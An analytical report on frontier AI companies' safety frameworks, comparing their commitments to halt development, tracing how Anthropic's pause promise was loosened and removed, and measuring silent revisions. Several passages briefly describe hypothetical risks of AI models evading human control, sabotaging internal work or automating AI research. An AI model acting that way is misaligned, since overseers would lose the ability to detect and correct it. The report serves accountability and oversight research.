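Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, one of which covers halting. For full marks, a company must commit to a proof-of-safety rule, under which it pauses development or deployment whenever it can't show that its safeguards meet the required level. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

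Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI got the highest score, 50 percent, which on the study's scale means a structured approach with important gaps. G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic got 25 percent, Google DeepMind and Naver got 10 percent, and Cohere got zero.

A company's overall score is a poor guide to its halt clause, because the halting criterion makes up only about 3 percent of the total under the study's weights. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent overall but came close to the bottom on halting, while xAI scored 16 percent overall and tied for the best score on halting.

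The four leaders lost their marks for different reasons:

- OpenAI's clause required it to specify safeguards for critical models, without showing that they worked. It took effect only once a model had passed the threshold, and it did not deal with withdrawing a released model.
- Anthropic, in a version of its policy that it has since replaced, committed to pausing the training of more capable models and to withdrawing a model as a last resort. Its wording on deployment was weaker, and it had not defined the interim measures it could use instead of stopping.
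- Meta clearly committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, and it was the only company to combine a clear commitment with a clear process. But its threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another available model could do the same, the clause might never apply.
- xAI had measurable limits for release but no threshold for stopping development and no process for withdrawing a model, and its shutdown clause left the decision open.

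xAI's score looks generous. Stelling and colleagues generally marked down discretionary wording and called this clause heavily hedged, yet they gave it the same score as Meta's much clearer commitment. This is probably partly because they gave xAI credit for its release limits as a way of putting deployment on hold. The scale is also coarse in the middle, where the only possible scores are 25, 50 and 75 percent. A reader who wants to know whether a company would have to stop a training run therefore needs to read the clause as well as the score.

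### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework. It explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

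The new framework covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework covers disasters that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The new framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also adds risks that the older one does not track as full categories, such as harmful manipulation, which includes interference in elections.

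But it covers fewer models and stages. It applies only to models that meet legal definitions based partly on training compute, a limit the Preparedness Framework doesn't have. Its risk procedures apply to models OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

The most important difference is in the halt clause. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the model "is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce it. The wording is firm, but the clause stops only a release, and "acceptable" has no numerical threshold. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for "continued development and internal use". OpenAI does not promise in the framework to stop developing a riskier model, though this approval condition might suggest that it would have to.

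This matters most for the strongest models. In cybersecurity, the new framework's highest tier describes nearly the same ability as the Preparedness Framework's critical level. A model like Astra is therefore covered by a promise to halt development in one document but only by a condition for release in the other. The highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control", and withholding such a model from customers would not remove the danger.

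The new framework also describes a sensible way of handling doubt, but OpenAI doesn't quite promise to keep using it. OpenAI reports that, out of caution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. A proof-of-safety rule works the same way, but "have treated" only describes past practice, which OpenAI could stop without breaking the framework. OpenAI does commit to publishing material changes to the framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days.

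### The halt clauses side by side

The table shows how six companies' frameworks dealt with halting when Stelling and colleagues scored them, along with OpenAI's newer framework.

| Framework | What it commits the company to | Main weakness | Score on halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Halting development of critical models until it has specified adequate standards | A written standard is enough to resume | 50% |
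| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not releasing a model while its risk exceeds acceptable levels | No promise to halt development | Published after the scoring |
| Meta | Stopping development if safeguards fail | The model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and loss of control is missing | 50% |
| xAI | Keeping released models within two benchmark limits | It only "may" shut down a dangerous system, and has no threshold for halting development | 50% |
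| Microsoft | Pausing development or deployment | The trigger is vague | 25% |
| Amazon | Applying "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, with a partial commitment to halt | It does not define the severe outcomes it wants to prevent | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Very little on halting | Much of the wording leaves the response to the company | 10% |

Some of these frameworks have changed since. Google DeepMind's score is for version 3.0, which version 3.1 replaced in April 2026. OpenAI plans to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together, and in September it was also working on a framework for its proposed safety cases. xAI's entry comes from the August 2025 text of its framework, which the company revises often. It's safest to check a company's website for a newer version before holding it to one of these clauses.

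### Why companies hedge

Companies have some good reasons to hedge, mainly because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models "exploratory and intended for illustration only", so it did not state how much of the risk it would accept. A strict rule based on a poor threshold will sometimes halt the wrong model. It can also forbid something useful. xAI gave the example of a model with dangerous hacking abilities that might prevent more attacks than it caused if only trusted defenders could use it.

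Rigid promises are also more likely to break. Taken literally, "halt further development" would have stopped the training that made Astra safer, and OpenAI carried on with part of the work. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave a long public explanation. If companies regularly break or withdraw firm commitments, outsiders may stop believing even those a company means to keep.

Stelling and colleagues partly accept this defence. They think flexible wording may suit a framework that helps a company learn how to manage new risks, but it makes the framework much less useful to outsiders who want to hold the company to account. The law may also make hedging more attractive, because California can now fine a company for violating its own framework, and a clause that says only what the company "may" do is very hard to violate.

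The defence is stronger for vague thresholds than for vague promises about what a company will do. If a company doesn't know where danger begins, it can leave the threshold partly to judgement and still promise firmly what it will do when its experts disagree. For example, it might promise to pause for a week whenever its safety team can't agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold, and to publish its reasons if it then continues. xAI could likewise have written a specific exception for trusted defenders, with a limit on who gets access, and kept the rest of its release rule firm. A general right to weigh benefits against risks allows exceptions in almost any other case too.

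Even a hedged clause shows outsiders which dangers a company has thought about, and so which are missing. xAI's framework left out AI that automates AI research, although such a model could quickly lead to more dangerous ones. Comparing a document's verbs also shows where the company was willing to commit itself. xAI set numerical conditions for release but said only that it "may" shut down a running system, which suggests that it wanted to keep more freedom over shutdown.

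Even a weak clause gives journalists, regulators and employees a specific question to ask. After a serious incident at xAI, they could ask whether the company had determined that its system was increasing the risk of catastrophe, and who made that decision. xAI would not have to answer, but it could less easily claim that the question had never come up.

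## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with a firm commitment to pause and now has a hedged one. Outsiders can follow the change closely because Anthropic keeps every version online, with notes on what it changed and why. The table quotes the commitment from five versions and states what Anthropic would have had to do to break it.

| Version | Operative words | What would have broken the promise |
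|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Scaling on while unable to follow its own safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Training or releasing a model without the safeguards its abilities called for |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | The same, but with a narrower security standard |
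| 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its safety recommendations | Nothing, outside a few cases that depend on competitors |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | Failing to consider a pause, which no outsider could show |

### What version 2.0 loosened

Even the 2023 promise was a little looser than it sounded, because the "and/or" let Anthropic comply with that sentence by delaying a release while it continued training. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes a firmer promise to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of danger. That is a fair reading of the whole policy, which also required protection against theft before Anthropic trained a dangerous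 model.

Version 2.0 kept the commitment but changed much of what would trigger it. The trigger for self-replication, a 50 percent score on a published list of tasks, became a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on the safeguards. Anthropic's reason was that a model with the level of ability it had first had in mind would not need ASL-3 protection.

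Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance and would instead make a written case that each model was far enough from the dangerous level. This was stricter in that it put the burden of proof on the company, but outsiders cannot repeat a written case the way they can repeat a published test. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety buffer and the rule that testers should use 1 percent of the training compute to draw out a model's abilities. In their place, it promised to match the efforts of likely attackers and to give "informal estimates" of how fast its models would improve.

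Parts of the revision strengthened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, asked for outside experts' views on its assessments, and promised reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards.

Alongside the new version, the company published a review of its first year, which listed two lapses besides the late round of tests and the weak testing techniques. Anthropic had replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, though the old text arguably required an update, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It responded to the weak techniques by tracking such gaps, and to the other three lapses by changing the rule. There was a sensible argument for each change, and Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had done much harm. But if a company relaxes most of the rules it breaks, its rules will end up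 following its practice.

A change in version 2.1, in March 2025, probably mattered more for a future pause. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Its reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Eleven months later, the company described its levels above ASL-3 as "largely undefined". A company that has promised to pause until its safeguards are good enough, but has not worked out what good enough means, cannot know how long the pause would last or whether it could ever end it.

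### The security standard that shrank before its first use

Version 2.2, whose footnote excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard, took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic first applied the standard later that month.

Anthropic gave two reasons in its change log. First, the ASL-3 rules for weapons mainly address the risk of large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, which reliably gets past a model's safeguards, is more likely to lead to this than theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. Second, the main worry about AI research was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

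The first argument is weaker than it looks because an employee who stole the weights could publish them, giving everyone a copy without safeguards. Anthropic could not undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak.

Under the older wording, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 from more of its own staff or hold the model back. Its explanation covers which threats matter but not whether its security already met the older standard. If its security fell short, this footnote may mark the closest the pause commitment came to stopping a model.

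### How version 3.0 removed the pause

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to one of the higher thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so crossing the threshold would probably not have forced a halt. The next threshold, for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, would have been much more demanding.

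Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) openly describes the main change. Anthropic had previously committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separated its own plans from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, which it no longer promised to follow alone.

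The announcement was less direct. In a long post about what had and had not worked, Anthropic never used the word "pause" and wrote instead of "more realistic unilateral commitments". On its policy page, it called version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and described the new reports and goals. Anthropic published marked-up copies of the four smaller revisions that followed, but not of this one. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not have helped readers much, but Anthropic could have helped them by stating in one sentence that the promise to pause was gone.

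### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a public event, with evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. But the results were ambiguous, and the company had a weak case for asking others to add safeguards when it had doubts itself. This uncertainty explains why the thresholds failed to create agreement. It is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because the old policy already required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous when in doubt.

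The second reason was that one company may be unable to build the safeguards that stronger models need. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that ranks the protection of model weights on a scale up to SL5, the level at which a company could stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND considered this "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. If the old policy required something like SL5, a pause could have lasted for years. But Anthropic's new recommendations call only for security roughly at SL4, one level lower, even for AI that automates research. SL4 is still very hard to reach, but the SL5 example makes Anthropic's own standard look further out of reach than it is.

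Competition was the third reason, and the one Anthropic put first in the policy itself. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and to influence everyone else. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise in advance.

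Finally, governments had not provided the help that Anthropic had expected to need at the higher levels. The company had hoped that the danger would be obvious by then, but it found that US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic and GovAI both credit frameworks like the RSP with shaping laws in California, New York and the EU. But Anthropic described those laws as requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which is much weaker than requiring everyone to stop together.

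Anthropic also said it could have kept the pause and defined the remaining safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this option because it thought it would betray the intention of the policy. This is the best argument in the announcement. A company that took this option could have spent years advertising a promise to pause without any risk of having to keep it, and outsiders would have had great difficulty noticing.

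Anthropic could instead have kept a smaller promise, such as pausing for a fixed time at each threshold and publishing what it learned. That would have limited what Anthropic lost by stopping alone, and it would not have depended on safeguards that nobody can build. Anthropic did not discuss this option in the announcement.

### Whether Anthropic had bound itself

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". One such decision may have been whether to work at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turn down. He does not name the RSP, but a public promise to pause is the kind of practice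 he had in mind.

A member of Anthropic's staff answered this complaint in advance in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The author expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might remove key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The author also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, like Odysseus to the mast, so that it could not give in later.

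Anthropic did have the right to revise the policy, but careless reading doesn't fully explain the impression. Version 2.2 opened by calling the policy "a public commitment" and presented the right to revise it much less prominently. The author's warning also concerned a situation in which rivals were not keeping similar commitments, whereas Anthropic justified version 3.0 partly by a situation it expected in the future.

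A promise that the company can revise still has some value, because the company must either halt or announce that it no longer intends to. Anthropic made that announcement in February 2026, but the people relying on the promise got no advance notice. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and version 3.0 took effect the day it was announced. If changes to the halt clause had required 90 days' notice, employees and outsiders could have objected while the old promise still applied. Anthropic would also have found it harder to drop the clause just as it was about to apply.

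### What the industry recommendations and the roadmap can stop

One of the four things that replaced Anthropic's pause commitment is its list of recommendations for the industry. For each dangerous ability, the list describes the case for safety that any developer should be able to make. For AI that automates research, for example, a developer should have a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. These standards are demanding, and in places clearer than the old undefined levels, but they don't stop anything by themselves. Anthropic uses them to guide its plans and lobbying, and has promised to delay its models to meet them only in certain situations that depend on competitors.

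The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments", and will grade itself on them. It also promises to try not to lower goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

One of Anthropic's goals was to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and was only moderately confident of success. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. Anthropic keeps the goal's original wording and date online so that anyone can check that it did not lower the target.

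This is a good way to make progress visible, but if Anthropic had missed the deadline, it would only have had to report that. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard could delay a model, and Anthropic credits the resulting pressure for its classifiers. Embarrassment may create some of the same pressure, but probably less when a valuable release is at stake.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic added a goal to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

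### What Risk Reports and outside review can stop

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers the dangers of its models and its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Previously, the risk had to be acceptable in itself. Under the new test, Anthropic could continue with a model it considered quite dangerous if it expected large enough benefits.

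The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must also approve the report, but only if Anthropic wants to continue largely because other companies' models make the extra risk from its own small. This requirement is the closest thing to a veto in the new policy. The people who can use it do not run the company day to day, but executives decide how much their case relies on the comparison with other companies.

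The reports also come too late to serve as a check before a model is used. Anthropic does not publish one for each release, although it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that only its staff use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model poses significantly more risk, by which time staff are already using it.

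Risk reports can still expose problems that a promise to halt would miss. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, highlighted the disclosure in Anthropic's 186-page August report of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which the company had not noticed earlier. As a result, Anthropic raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

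Anthropic began using these safeguards in May 2025 and disclosed the eleven-month gap in August 2026, so at least five months of the gap fell while version 2.2 was in force. That version required effective protection against misuse. If the gap was serious enough to fall short of that standard, Anthropic broke its commitment for months, and the old pause clause could not have halted anything because nobody knew its condition had been met.

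Outside review is the last of the four replacements. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion, but they cannot block a model.

Anthropic has gone further than it had to. In its February report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. METR criticised the argument but did not find that the risk was high. Still, nothing in the policy required Anthropic to halt when an outside expert found its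 case for safety inadequate.

Since April the trustees have also been able to request a review themselves. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not requested one for the August report, and he thought they should next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, with access to a private version.

Some later changes added scrutiny, but version 3.4 reduced it. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would see the complete reports. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard because staff could object if the public version left out too much. Version 3.4 limited the complete reports to at least 200 employees and gave the rest a lightly edited copy. Anthropic's stated reasons were that the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. Many employees could still object under this version, provided that Anthropic does not choose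 the 200 for their agreement.

### The threshold that Anthropic crossed in November

The new policy's highest threshold is for AI that automates AI research. A company can cross it if the rate of progress doubles and AI doing the research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. Under the current definition, if models normally gain 9x a year in effective compute, a doubled rate would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81x, a year.

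The second revision, on 8 July, made the threshold harder to reach in one situation. If a shortage of computing power would have halved this year's progress but AI tools kept it at last year's pace, the tools would have doubled progress compared with a world without them. Anthropic would not count this doubling, because the models would be improving no faster than before. This choice is defensible. Anthropic explained in the change log that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

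In the August report, the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. With the 9x baseline above, that would be about 76x a year, compared with 81x for a factor of 2. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the factor was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

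METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned. Five days later, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had shown. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The evidence was also hard to access because Anthropic had kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. The company wanted to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work.

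Acting on a forecast is sensible, since benchmarks show faster progress only after it has happened. But the finding did not require a halt. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and outside review of its Risk Reports. Even the review requirement is open to interpretation. It applies to models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had done so, though it called that assessment uncertain.

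It is hard to know what the old policy would have required. Version 2.2 also dealt with individual models, so Anthropic could have made the same distinction and continued. But once a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards or stop.

### A promise that ended in public

There is no public sign that the old clause halted anything in the 29 months it was in force. Anthropic's remark in February 2026 that no developer had yet paused for safety while others moved ahead also suggests that it didn't. The clause still had an effect, because the company built its ASL-3 safeguards in time to avoid a halt, and it never had to choose between keeping the promise and training a model it wanted.

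All of Anthropic's known pauses came after it dropped its pause commitment. In the summer it paused the training of unreleased models, and in November it delayed pre-training its next one. These pauses count against the idea that Anthropic dropped the commitment because it was unwilling to stop. They are weaker evidence that the commitment was unnecessary, since models had become more dangerous by then and the summer pause followed two incidents. Anthropic also chose when to stop and for how long, which the old policy was supposed to settle in advance.

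Anthropic removed the pause commitment openly. It published a dated new text with its reasons, and critics could respond the same week. It could instead have eroded the commitment quietly by keeping the pause and defining the missing safety levels so that they were easy to meet. But some erosion had already happened. By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the fixed tests, the safety buffer and the duty to define the next level in advance, and had narrowed the security standard to cover fewer potential thieves. It had disclosed these changes one at a time, and most had a reasonable explanation. Together, they weakened the commitment before its removal by making it much harder to tell when the company would have to pause.

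Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause rests mostly on trust in the company's judgement. In September, seven months after version 3.0, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. In his November essay, he still described pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than any in the RSP, since it would apply whatever rivals did, but it depends on Anthropic's leaders changing their minds, which nobody outside the company could check. Amodei also wrote that he hopes to formalise the company's recent voluntary steps over time. As of 2 December 2026, the current policy on Anthropic's website was still version 3.4, which only requires the company to "strongly consider" a pause.

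## Detecting when a commitment has been weakened

Outsiders knew at once that Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February 2026. Finding out which individual promises a company has loosened takes more work, especially when the company explains the revision briefly or not at all. Zhu's study of silent revision is the most thorough attempt so far, and a journalist or regulator could copy its method with ordinary software and some patience.

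### Comparing two versions

The first step is to save every version, because companies don't always keep the old ones online. Zhu could not retrieve three earlier versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet California's AI law. Anthropic lists what it changed in each version, but nobody outside the company can check the list without the old texts.

Companies can change a document without changing its version number, as they did with nine of the files Zhu collected. Most of these edits fixed typing errors and the like, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models its framework covered. The framework then covered only models that exceed the most capable existing ones, not those that match them. Zhu recorded a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character, which makes such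 replacements easy to spot.

Next, the reader matches each commitment in the old version to its successor in the new one. Zhu counted any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, however weakly, and matched statements by subject, wherever they appeared in the document. Matching takes judgement. Zhu matched Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause to a passage in version 2.0 about acting promptly to reduce risk when safeguards are late, and counted the promise as weakened. But version 2.0 also contained a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A reader who matched the pause to that sentence might have decided that Anthropic had retained the promise.

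The third step is to code the direction of each change. Zhu treated a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a test result. To judge strength, Zhu ranked the verbs, from "will" down to "may". For example, Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had promised in February to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but its August 2025 revision said it "may" do so. This change weakened the commitment, even though its subject stayed the same. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

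Finally, the reader compares each change with what the company published about the revision. These examples from Zhu's data show the possible results:

| Change | The company's account | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta will now release a "high" risk model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough | States that "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Microsoft will discuss improving its framework every twelve months instead of every six | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
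| OpenAI no longer promises to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments | Does not appear in its list of twelve changes | Silent |
| xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general test of acceptable risk | None published | Outside the calculation |

Microsoft's entry is accurate, but a reader could not learn from it that the reviews had become half as frequent.

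### How much the companies leave out

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's own account does not identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways, depending on whether a vague mention counts as disclosure:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. xAI published no account for its four pairs, which leaves eight pairs with 392 material changes. The lenient rate includes only the 118 silent changes and is 30 percent (118/392). The strict rate also includes the 134 partially announced changes and is 64 percent (252/392). For Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0, the lenient rate is 31 percent (27/86) and the strict rate is 67 percent (58/86).

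A well-known revision can contain changes that hardly anyone noticed. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline. It also moved its commitments on security audits into the Frontier Compliance Framework, but did not direct readers there in that account.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because they depend on how finely a reader divides the text. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The lenient rate also fell from 53 percent to 30 percent during the study, when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and decided that many "silent" changes had been mentioned vaguely. The strict rate fell only from 67 percent to 64 percent.

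Language models did all the independent checks of Zhu's coding. Agreement was good on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much worse on whether the company had announced it. On that last question, two models' agreement with Zhu on a sample of changes was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, which is a minor concern because the study includes Anthropic. Zhu has released the material, so people or another developer's models could repeat the coding.

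It is also hard to know whether 64 percent is unusually high, because nobody has calculated the same rate for documents such as airlines' safety manuals or banks' risk policies.

### Are weakenings harder to find?

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent if any one company is left out. It applies only to existing commitments, and excludes 173 entirely new ones. If each new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48 percent of all changes. That is probably too generous, since a new commitment can be trivial and 57 of them came from a single revision by Meta.

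On the strict count, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The full breakdown, which follows from Zhu's figures, shows where the difference comes from:

| Direction | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |

The difference almost disappears in the last column, which gives the lenient rate, and chance could easily explain what remains. Companies failed to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings. When they did mention a change, they were more likely to describe it clearly if it made the framework stronger.

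This finding is narrower than it first appears, and it depends on the distinction between clear and vague mentions, where the coders disagreed most. Zhu's significance test also treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and an account. The finding is supported by seven of the eight revisions, though the difference is only two percentage points in Anthropic's version 3.0, and Anthropic's first revision shows the opposite pattern.

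### Redlines, lists and long explanations

When companies revise a framework, some publish a redline, which is a copy with every edit marked. Others publish a list of changes or a narrative, usually a blog post. A redline has a silent revision rate of zero by definition, because every edit is visible. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, but a reader with only the two written summaries would have missed two of them on the strict count.

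Lists did slightly better than narratives, with strict rates of 61 and 70 percent. To check whether this gap could be due to chance, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions "narrative". In 13 percent of these, the gap was at least as large as the real one, so the study does not show that lists are better.

Writing more does not seem to help much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long. Listing more separate items may help, but the evidence is weak. Zhu found that the number of items a company listed had a stronger link to the strict rate than length did, and compared OpenAI, which listed twelve and had a rate of 57 percent, with Microsoft, which listed six and had a rate of 86 percent. But OpenAI had made 42 material changes and Microsoft 21, so both listed one item for every three and a half changes. Across all eight revisions, the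 number of items per change had almost no relation to the rate.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this requirement. California and the EU already require companies to explain their revisions, but a company can explain why it revised a framework without identifying each promise it changed.

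Redlines alone aren't enough, though, because they don't show whether a change makes a promise stronger or weaker. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, a list that pairs each old promise with its replacement would be more useful. Making one would take little extra work for a company whose lawyers and safety staff have already gone through both texts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows two versions together, and the newer one adds a changelog section.

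### Oversight or window dressing

Sociologists have two explanations for how such gaps arise, and Zhu considers both. Diane Vaughan developed the first, structural secrecy, in her 1996 book on the decision behind the fatal 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. People in a large organisation specialise, so each sees only part of its work. The organisation can therefore drift far from its own rules without anyone seeing the whole drift or trying to hide it. The staff who write a safety framework's changelog know what they set out to do, such as making safeguards more flexible, but they may not notice every promise that changed as a result.

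The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders one set of rules but works differently. Such a company has a reason to advertise the rules it adds and to be vague about the ones it loosens.

Structural secrecy would produce patchy accounts, but unlike decoupling, it gives no reason for weakenings to be harder to find than strengthenings. Zhu therefore thinks the many vague mentions fit structural secrecy, while the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling. The case for decoupling is modest because that difference vanishes on the lenient count. The difference also has an innocent explanation, since staff who worked hard on a new safeguard may simply describe it with more enthusiasm. A change's absence from the changelog does not show that anyone meant to conceal it.

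An outsider can learn a little more by telling the company what it left out. If the omission was an oversight, the company should be able to easily add the change to its account, so a refusal would be more suspicious.

### Missing and late reports

Outsiders need to compare a company's framework with its behaviour to detect that it has stopped doing what the framework requires, because comparing texts can't reveal this. The easiest place to start is the system card or model card, the report a company publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests.

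In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI made a commitment that is simple to check. It said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found that none of OpenAI's major releases since then, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, had come with these tiers.

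OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and pointed to the assessments of both models it had published under its Preparedness Framework. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks and weapons, which both frameworks cover, but poor for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but outsiders can see only that the system cards omit them.

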